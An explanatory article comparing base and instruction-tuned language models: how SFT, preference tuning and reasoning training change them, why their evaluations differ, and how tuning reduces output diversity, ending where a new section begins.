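# Base and instruction-tuned language models compared: writing text and finding errors in it

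## What instruction tuning does to a base model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the same network further, on much less data, to answer requests. The result is an instruction-tuned model, also called an instruct model or chat model. ChatGPT and Claude use models of this type. The main users of base models are researchers and developers who build on them.

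Base and instruction-tuned models differ in how they write and in how they evaluate what they have written. Both differences come from what each stage of training rewards.

### What a base model does with a question

For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the token that came next. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

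The pretraining loss does not distinguish good text from bad. Each token of a wrong answer on a forum counts as much as each token of a right one in a textbook. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to be aware of it, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a developer wants the model to recognize common programming mistakes without making them. A base model has to learn what errors look like in order to predict them, and its training does not discourage it from producing them.

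A base model given a bare question continues the document in which that question would appear. Sometimes the continuation is an answer, but often it is another question, because questions on the web come in quizzes, exams and lists of writing prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose the prompts to show this behavior but did not select the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so an answer is one of several likely continuations.

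Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a milder case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start writing about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

To get a particular kind of text from a base model, one can write the opening of a document that would naturally continue that way. In a simple example from the machine-learning writer Raschka, the prompt ends with "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". This resembles a common pattern of text, so a base model may well continue with "Paris". For longer pieces, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests "This is a 1000 word essay on..." in place of "Write me a 1000 word essay on...". The method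 works less well when a request has several constraints, such as a particular output format and no other text.

Few-shot prompting is the usual way to get a task done with a base model. The user puts several solved examples in the prompt, then the unsolved case, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token window, and compared this with one-shot prompting (a single example) and zero-shot prompting (an instruction only). The network's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the prompt. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The gap between the three settings often grew with model size.

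### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are pairs of a request $I$ and a good response $C$, which people or another model wrote, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(c_t \mid I, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}).$$

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that the training objective sums over only the response tokens. The model conditions on the request but isn't trained to predict it. After training on enough pairs of requests and responses, the model is by far most likely to follow a request with an answer, and it no longer adds more assignments as GPT-3 did.

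Leaving prompt tokens out of the loss is a convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports on 525 models trained with different weights on prompt and response tokens, and recommends tuning the two weights separately instead of using the conventional loss. With either loss, SFT rewards the model only for matching the wording of the demonstration, even when a different response would have been just as good. SFT also includes no bad responses marked as bad.

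SFT is also where the model learns its chat template, the special tokens that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Take the question of which planet has the shortest year. As a plain prompt for a base model it could run:

> Question: Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. The answer is (

The model's next token is its answer. In a chat template, a special token opens the user's turn, which contains the same question. Another token closes that turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. These tokens are reserved because a user might ask about an ordinary string such as "User:", which could then be confused with a marker. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses both forms to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. It gives the base model a plain prompt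 like the one above, and the tuned model a user's turn followed by an assistant's turn that has already begun.

The template also prompts the model to write as a character, the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted the internal direction that corresponds to this persona from two instruction-tuned models, then steered the matching base models along it. Their continuations of "My job is to" shifted towards the voices of helpful kinds of people. This suggests that the assistant comes largely from characters the base model could already write, and that post-training adds further traits, such as being an AI.

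### Preference tuning

Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and preference tuning makes use of that. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

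where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer $y_w$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own samples score highly, minus a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(y)] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the outputs from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

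Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in this way. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a later open recipe, credits models like InstructGPT with establishing the standard sequence of instruction tuning followed by preference tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked four to nine outputs at a time for the reward model, which used 33,000. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels.

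Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt for GPT-3, and using such a prompt closed part of the gap, reducing the 85% to 71%. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The figures measure labellers' preferences rather than correctness, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

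OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that instruction tuning GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and suggests for that reason that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches for the same objective without a reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups the two under the heading of preference fine-tuning. DPO takes the pairs of preferred and rejected responses and minimises

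$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $\beta \log (p / p_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward $r$. The language model therefore acts as its own reward model, and a response scores higher the more tuning has raised its probability.

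DPO trains a model on the contrast between two responses, while SFT trains it to copy one, so the same responses can improve a model under DPO and make it worse under SFT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a family of fully open models built at the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further SFT on responses from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. When the team used the same responses as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half, the average rose to 72.9. Imitating the larger model's responses no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the difference between them and much worse ones.

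### Reasoning training

The newest stage replaces human preference with automatic checks where possible. The model attempts a problem, usually writing a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and a program checks whether the answer is right. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, the checker runs test cases, and for instructions with explicit constraints, it returns 1 only if the response meets all of them. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

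The algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups.

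For mathematics, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a response with a faulty reasoning step still gets the full reward if its answer is correct. Checking the work increases the reward only to the extent that it makes correct answers more frequent.

Besides using reinforcement learning, developers can fine-tune a model on long reasoning that another model has written. Olmo 3 Think combines both methods. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning largely from two other models, and is followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. The stages and their order vary between models. Apertus 1.5, one of the open models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, while a variant called Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

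The base models that instruction tuning starts from have also changed. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and reasoning traces late in Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for the training that follows. It is still a base model, since it has only been trained to predict tokens, but its training data contains far more requests paired with answers than web text alone would.

### How reward training concentrates probability

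The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and it explains a good deal about how tuned models behave. Write $p_{\text{base}}$ for the model at the start of reward training (in the usual pipeline that is the SFT model, in RL-Zero the raw base model). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer $y$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero:

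$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best model under this objective is the old model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. An answer to which the old model gave zero probability stays at zero. For the rest, modest differences in reward turn into large differences in probability. Take three possible answers and $\beta = 0.25$:

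| Answer | Base probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Answer B got half the reward of A and has all but disappeared.

Tuning makes the model's output less diverse. Two samples from the base model agree 38% of the time, and two from the tuned model agree 85% of the time. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured a similar loss in Olmo 3. Tuning can also make the model overconfident. It raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.92 because A scored well, and nothing in the formula ties 0.92 to the chance that A is true. If 0.5 was a reasonable estimate of that chance, 0.92 is too high, unless the reward tracks correctness closely enough to justify the increase.

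In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the concentration follows from the objective itself, whatever algorithm is used, and that common settings make it worse. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a low value they use as an example, almost any difference in reward puts nearly all the probability on one answer. The effect is different on checkable problems, because all correct answers get the same reward. Suppose A and B above are both correct, with reward 1, and C is wrong. The tuned probabilities are then about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.005. C almost disappears, but A and B keep their original ratio of five to three. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ does not help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one.

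The formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model more than it describes any finished model. Training stops before it reaches the optimum, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning drops the KL penalty. Without the penalty, every mixture of top-scoring answers satisfies the objective equally well, so the mixture a model ends up with depends on the path training took.

### The acts that "self-critique" covers

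Researchers use "self-critique" for several things a model can do with its own output, and results for one often don't apply to another. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 and writes 398, when the right answer is 408.

The model could score its answer of 398, for example by giving it a 30% chance of being right. If it had sampled both 398 and 408, it could choose between them. It could verify the answer by declaring 398 correct or incorrect without seeing an alternative. It could name the flaw, which is that 340 plus 68 is 408 and it dropped a ten when adding. Or it could correct the answer to 408.

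Choosing between answers requires only a ranking, and a model can rank two wrong answers correctly without noticing that both are wrong. Verification also requires a cut-off for accepting an answer. A verifier can score well without detecting any errors. If a model solves 90% of its problems, a verifier that approves everything is right 90% of the time. Correction can succeed without a diagnosis if the model solves the problem again and happens to get it right. A model can also diagnose an error correctly and then fail to fix it.

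Scoring a text, verifying it and naming its flaws also differ in how difficult they are for a base model. Scoring takes almost no extra work, because a base model assigns a probability to any text. Verification can be done with a plain prompt that ends just before the word "correct" or "incorrect". Naming a flaw requires open-ended writing in response to a request, which base models do worst when the prompt has no examples.

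Post-training also rewards discrimination, critique and correction unevenly. DPO directly trains a form of discrimination, since the tuned model's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, rank the preferred answer above the rejected one. But the loss does not require the model to be able to state that ranking in words. SFT teaches a model to name flaws only if the demonstrations include critiques. Reasoning training rewards correction if it happens before the final answer, when it can still change the answer being checked.

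## Why the two types are tested separately

Developers mostly use different prompts for base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and mark the answers differently. They do this because nearly every setting that a shared test would have to fix favors one type over the other, even though giving both models the same test is the obvious way to find out what post-training changes.

### The prompt

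A base model does best with solved examples to continue, while an instruction-tuned model is trained to answer a request inside its chat template. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on the models before Olmo 3, describes testing base models with standardized prompts that contain a few solved examples. The institute tests the tuned Olmo 3 models without examples.

Giving both types the same prompt may put base models at a disadvantage if its format is unfamiliar to them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave 37 base and post-trained models the same instructions, which asked them to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The base versions of Llama 3 did badly. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the unfamiliar question-and-answer format and left those models out of their analysis of how post-training affects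 verifiers.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave each model the first 500 words of a human-written text to continue, a task that suits base models. The base models did this without instructions. The tuned models tended to treat the extract as a problem to solve, and would summarize it, rate it or answer questions in it. The researchers therefore gave the tuned models a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, asking for a continuation "in the same manner and style". As a result, only the tuned models were explicitly told to match the style.

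Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, gave both base and tuned models two or three solved examples, formatted with the markers each model had seen in training. This reduces the difference between the prompts but doesn't remove it.

The prompt can affect a model's score more than the training being studied. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments on base models in which fixing the prompt template raised scores more than the training did. If training raises a score partly by teaching the model the test's format, that part of the gain looks like new ability in a before-and-after comparison.

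### Scoring

A multiple-choice test does not require the model to write anything. Software can read off the probability that the model gives to each option and take the highest. For an option $a$ of $n$ tokens after a question $q$, a common score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Dividing by $n$ stops long options from losing just because they are long.

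The options can be letters or full texts, and the choice greatly affects a base model's score. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset for pretraining, uses the full text of each option because models early in training choose letters at random. In the earlier question about the planet with the shortest year, such a model may already give "Mercury" a higher probability than "Venus" without having learned that "B" can stand for Mercury. If the options are letters, its answer will still be random.

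For their smallest models, Ettinger and colleagues measure the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, instead of having the model choose an answer. Small models perform at chance on many mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, so accuracy can't show whether one training dataset is better than another. The probability of the correct answer can rise before the model gets any more questions right.

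Neither method suits instruction-tuned models especially well. These models often open a reply with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure", as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) points out, so the probabilities at the first token are a poor guide to the answer that follows. The paper avoids this by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. Scoring a full reference answer can also mislead, because a tuned model may be able to answer correctly but still give the reference wording a low probability if it would phrase the answer differently.

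Scoring options directly also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, and many tuned models perform best when they reason first. Lu and colleagues had their verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, citing earlier work in which such verdicts were more stable than multiple-choice ones. But when models write freely, a program has to find the answer in the text.

### Outputs with no readable answer

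Base models often fail to put an answer where the program looks for it. Suppose a verifier gives a readable verdict 60% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. Its accuracy depends on how the researcher treats the other 40%. The table adds a second verifier that gives a readable verdict 98% of the time but is right in only 66% of those cases.

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | First verifier | Second verifier |
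|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 42% | 65% |
| Drop them | 70% | 66% |
| Replace them with coin flips | 62% | 66% |

The first verifier scores higher only if unreadable verdicts are dropped. Even then, 70% may overstate its accuracy, because a model may follow the format more often on easy problems. Counting unreadable verdicts as wrong shows how useful the verifier would be as it stands, but doesn't separate poor judgment from poor formatting. Readers can work out all three figures if a paper reports the share of readable verdicts alongside the accuracy.

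Lu and colleagues treat base and post-trained models as distinct families because the two often behave very differently. When a base Llama 3 model checks the answers of a tuned Llama 3 model, they count this as verification across families, as they do when a Llama model checks a Qwen model. They also drop outputs that lack a boxed answer, including any response that reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving one, and they publish the share of solver outputs dropped for each model.

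Jiang and colleagues have a model generate several answers and then choose the best one by number. If the model doesn't give a valid number, it gets the score of its worst candidate. On a task with right and wrong answers, an invalid choice therefore counts as right only if every candidate is right. They regard this as lenient, since an unreadable answer in the generation phase scores zero. Invalid choices were often under 5% of the total, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that these did not much affect the results. But even a few percent could matter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the gap they measured between choosing an answer and generating one was under four points for all five Llama base models.

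While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues did short test runs in which they continued a base model's training on conversations that included the special tokens of a chat template. The model then produced those tokens in its answers and scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 when the same conversations had no template and 46.02 when ordinary text replaced the special tokens. They attribute the zero mainly to the scoring program's failure to extract answers, so it is almost no evidence of how well the model does arithmetic. For the final training data, they removed the template and put blank lines between messages.

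### Temperature

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software draws each token $y$ with probability

$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, the most likely token always wins.

Temperature affects the two types unequally, so using the same setting for both can make a comparison unfair. In the earlier example of reward training with three possible answers, if each answer is a single token, two samples at temperature 1 differ 62% of the time for the base model and 15% of the time for the tuned model. At 0.6, the figures are 55% and 2.8%. Lowering the temperature reduces the tuned model's diversity from about a quarter of the base model's to about a twentieth, without changing either model's weights.

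Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison controlled, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature rules out the objection that the models differ only in how they were sampled. Lu and colleagues used 0.7 throughout. Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 to generate candidates, since they needed the candidates to differ, and 0 to choose among them.

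Very low temperatures can also make models repeat themselves. Milička and colleagues tested most models at both 0 and 1, but had to exclude the runs at 0 in which a model repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely. Results at several temperatures are more informative than results at one, because they show whether a difference between two models persists when the temperature changes.

### What counts as a base model's "own" answer

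A further difficulty in testing self-critique is that a chat template marks some text as the assistant's, so an instruction-tuned model can be given an answer as if the model had already written it. In an experiment on confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then ask the model how likely it is to be correct. They test all four options of each multiple-choice question, including ones the model would not have picked. The model's "own" answer here therefore means one placed in the assistant's turn, whether or not the model produced it.

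Lu and colleagues use "self-verification" in a different sense, to mean a model checking an answer that the same model generated. The prompt presents the answer as a student's work and casts the model as the teacher. It doesn't identify the answer as the model's, so the model could recognize it only by its content or style.

A base model can in principle take Lu and colleagues' test, but the other test has no real equivalent for base models because they have no assistant role. A researcher can write a dialogue with a speaker called "Assistant" and have the base model continue it, but the base model treats that speaker like any other character in a document. If it has the character defend a wrong answer, it may be predicting how such a character would behave, and the result would be hard to compare with a tuned model's defense of an answer from its own earlier turn.

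### The separate benchmarks for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues test base and tuned models separately, without trying to put them on one scale. For base models they built OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks meant mainly to help choose training data. Its Easy suite scores a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer, and is used for experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters. Its Main suite, for larger runs, has multiple-choice and short-answer questions, mathematics and code. They held back four more benchmarks until the models were finished, to check that they had not tuned their decisions to the tests.

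The team also chose tasks for how informative they are about a base model. They used 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open models to group tasks that rank models similarly. They removed some noisy tasks, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between favoring the more common answer and the less common one.

The chat suite for tuned models has no solved examples. Models sample at a temperature of 0.6 and can write up to 32,768 tokens. The scoring software deletes the reasoning and looks for an answer in the rest. The suite also includes tasks that would make little sense for a base model, such as following precise formatting instructions and holding an open-ended conversation.

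Some benchmarks appear in both collections, but the scores aren't directly comparable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scores 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they score 76.2 and 86.4. The Think model had different prompts and a lot of room to reason, so the differences reflect both training and test conditions.

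The team does connect the two collections by giving candidate base models a quick round of instruction tuning and then running the chat suite on them. Between the first and third versions of the late-stage training data, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, while the score after tuning rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. By the fifth version, the base score was 53.1 and the score after tuning was 37.3. Base models that scored higher usually also scored higher after tuning, but the size of the gain on one suite did not reliably predict the gain on the other.

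### Designs that separate the causes

The simplest improvement on comparing unrelated models is to compare a base model with the tuned model its developer made from it. Lu and colleagues study 12 base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families alongside their post-trained versions, and Jiang and colleagues use Llama 2 and Llama 3 in both forms. The two models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining data, but they still differ in all of post-training, including its data.

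This limits what comparing a base model with its tuned version can show about any particular training method. Lu and colleagues found that post-training improved average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. They treat their comparison as mainly about GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning described earlier. But the comparison can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of the accompanying fine-tuning, or from the tuned models' greater familiarity with requests for a boxed answer.

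Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues add a third condition to each pair. They run the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The first two runs differ only in the weights, and the last two have the same weights but different prompts. They also read confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, which avoids sampling and parsing. Across six pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they attribute most of the loss of calibration to tuning and a smaller part to the template.

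The separation isn't perfect. The plain prompt introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", while the chat version is an instruction to answer the question, so the wording changes along with the template. A plain prompt is also unusual input for a tuned model. The experiment doesn't include a run of the base model with the chat template, whose special tokens a base model ordinarily hasn't learned to use. It therefore can't show whether the template has an effect of its own or only works on weights trained to use it.

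Researchers need to test intermediate checkpoints to find out which part of post-training matters. Karouzos and colleagues test 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. These are the base model, three stages of the Think version, three stages of the Instruct version and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. The researchers also run the Think models with an empty reasoning block to separate the effect of writing out reasoning from that of having trained on it.

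Here too, several things change at once. The Instruct version starts its SFT from the Think model that has already been through SFT, so the two versions were not trained independently from the base model. They also use different training data at the same stage. In both versions, DPO is applied to a model that SFT has already changed, so its effect may differ from the effect it would have on a base model. Six of the 15 tasks also overlap with the post-training data by 7% to 30%, although Karouzos and colleagues report the same patterns on the other nine.

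### What recent base models have already seen

All of these designs assume that the base model shows what a network is like before anyone trains it to be an assistant, which is only partly true for recent models.

After pretraining Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues trained it on another 100 billion in a stage called midtraining. About 6% of those tokens were instruction data and about 8% were reasoning traces, mostly written by other models. The instruction data included conversations from the supervised fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier family of tuned models. The long-context stage that followed took two-thirds of its tokens from the same mix.

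Adding the instruction data and reasoning traces raised the base model's scores before any post-training. In a test that held the total number of tokens constant, the average score rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Midtraining as a whole had a much larger effect, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, though it fell to 54.4 after the long-context stage. Much of the midtraining data consisted of synthetic mathematics problems and code, so only part of this gain can come from the assistant-style material. Still, estimates of what post-training adds would differ greatly depending on whether they start from the checkpoint before midtraining or from the finished base model.

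Some of Olmo 3's midtraining data involves finding errors. The team had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write about 2.3 billion tokens of reasoning on tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem, and included about 840 million of them in the mix. They built the tasks from problems annotated with common pitfalls and ways to verify a solution. In a small test run, adding the data raised scores on one programming benchmark by 14 points and on another by 20. If the Olmo 3 base model checks its work, it may have learned to do so from demonstrations that developers included for that purpose, so this behavior is weak evidence that ordinary text prediction teaches self-correction.

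Ordinary web text has changed as well. Olmo 3's main web data runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it could include chatbot output that people had posted online. The filtering may also favor pages that read like chatbot output. The team scored pages with a quality classifier whose positive examples included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times.

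Milička and colleagues raise the same concern about the base versions of Llama and Mistral, because nobody outside the companies can rule out that these models were trained on other models' output. They chose OpenAI's older davinci-002 as their main base model and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before atomic testing. An older model is less likely to have been trained on such output, but it is also weaker, and no current tuned model descends from it.

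In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for adding pretraining data that resembles an evaluation. They distinguish this from cheating, since the data need not contain any test questions. On MMLU, newer models appear to gain more than older ones from the same amount of pretraining compute. To correct for differences in preparation, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it, and found that new and old models then followed the same scaling law. This suggests that much of the newer models' apparent advantage came from preparation for the format.

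The remedy works well for comparing base models with each other. It is harder to apply to a base model and its tuned version, because fine-tuning on tasks is a form of the tuning being studied. After it, the base model is no longer strictly a base model. The comparison could still show whether a tuned model has an advantage that a little fine-tuning doesn't remove, which is a useful but narrower question.

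Actual test questions also get into training data. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks in the existing datasets they collected for midtraining, and removed the matches they detected. Such leaks don't always raise scores. GSM8K had leaked in full, yet the model did better on it after the team removed the leaked copies. The developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same effect and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test. For most models, only the developer can run this kind of check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, note that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it without the training data.

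### Which base models are available

Comparing the two types also requires base weights, which developers don't release for all their models. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen3 32B, the main rival to their largest Think model, has no released base version. The Qwen3 pairs that Lu and colleagues test therefore stop at 14 billion parameters, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter pair. Lu and colleagues also had no base models to compare with their DeepSeek reasoning models.

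Fully open projects release more than the final weights. The Allen Institute also released Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints and training data, which is why so much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from the Olmo family. Another open project, LLM360, uploaded an updated pretraining checkpoint of its 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 in January 2026. Comparing the base and tuned versions of a closed model is usually impossible. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could include GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo only in their tuned forms. The matched evidence therefore comes mainly from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families.

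## Comparing the text that the two types write

When a request has many acceptable answers, base models usually give a wider range of answers than their instruction-tuned versions. They also give more unacceptable answers, so anyone comparing the two has to separate useful variety from mistakes. This is easiest on tasks where the ideal distribution of answers is known, such as picking a random number.

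### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned models built on it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. The other three came from the Tülu 3 recipe: an SFT model, a DPO model, and the full version, which adds reinforcement learning. The researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers, and measured the distance from an even spread with

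$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is how often number $i$ came up and $E_i$ is how often it should have. The base models were less even than a true random generator, but the tuned models were roughly ten times worse than the base models, or more. Llama Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, though by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

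Raising the temperature did not remove the difference. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each tuned model's temperature until the entropy of its next-token distribution (how spread out the probabilities are) at least matched the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', apparently because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

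The tuned models did better when asked for ten numbers in a row. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 should have none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

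West and Potts had to estimate each distribution from samples, and they tested only one family. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided both limits by calculating the probability of every possible answer directly, for 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The measure is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|P(n) - \frac{1}{N}\right|.$$

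For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning increased this distance in all 15 pairs. The smallest increase was in SmolLM2 1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, close to the maximum possible distance of 0.967. The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of more than 0.999.

The most likely number varied between models. For Qwen3 1.7B, 17 was the most likely before tuning, and 15 had 99% of the probability afterwards. Tuned models had some tendencies in common, such as avoiding round numbers. For numbers between 1 and 100, the median base model gave multiples of ten about 92% of the probability that a uniform choice would give them, and the median tuned model gave them almost none. The base models' prompts included two solved examples and the tuned models' prompts included none, but this difference seems unlikely to explain changes this large.

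Forbidding a tuned model's most common answer doesn't make its choices random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a tuned model asked for a number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

### Games that punish predictability

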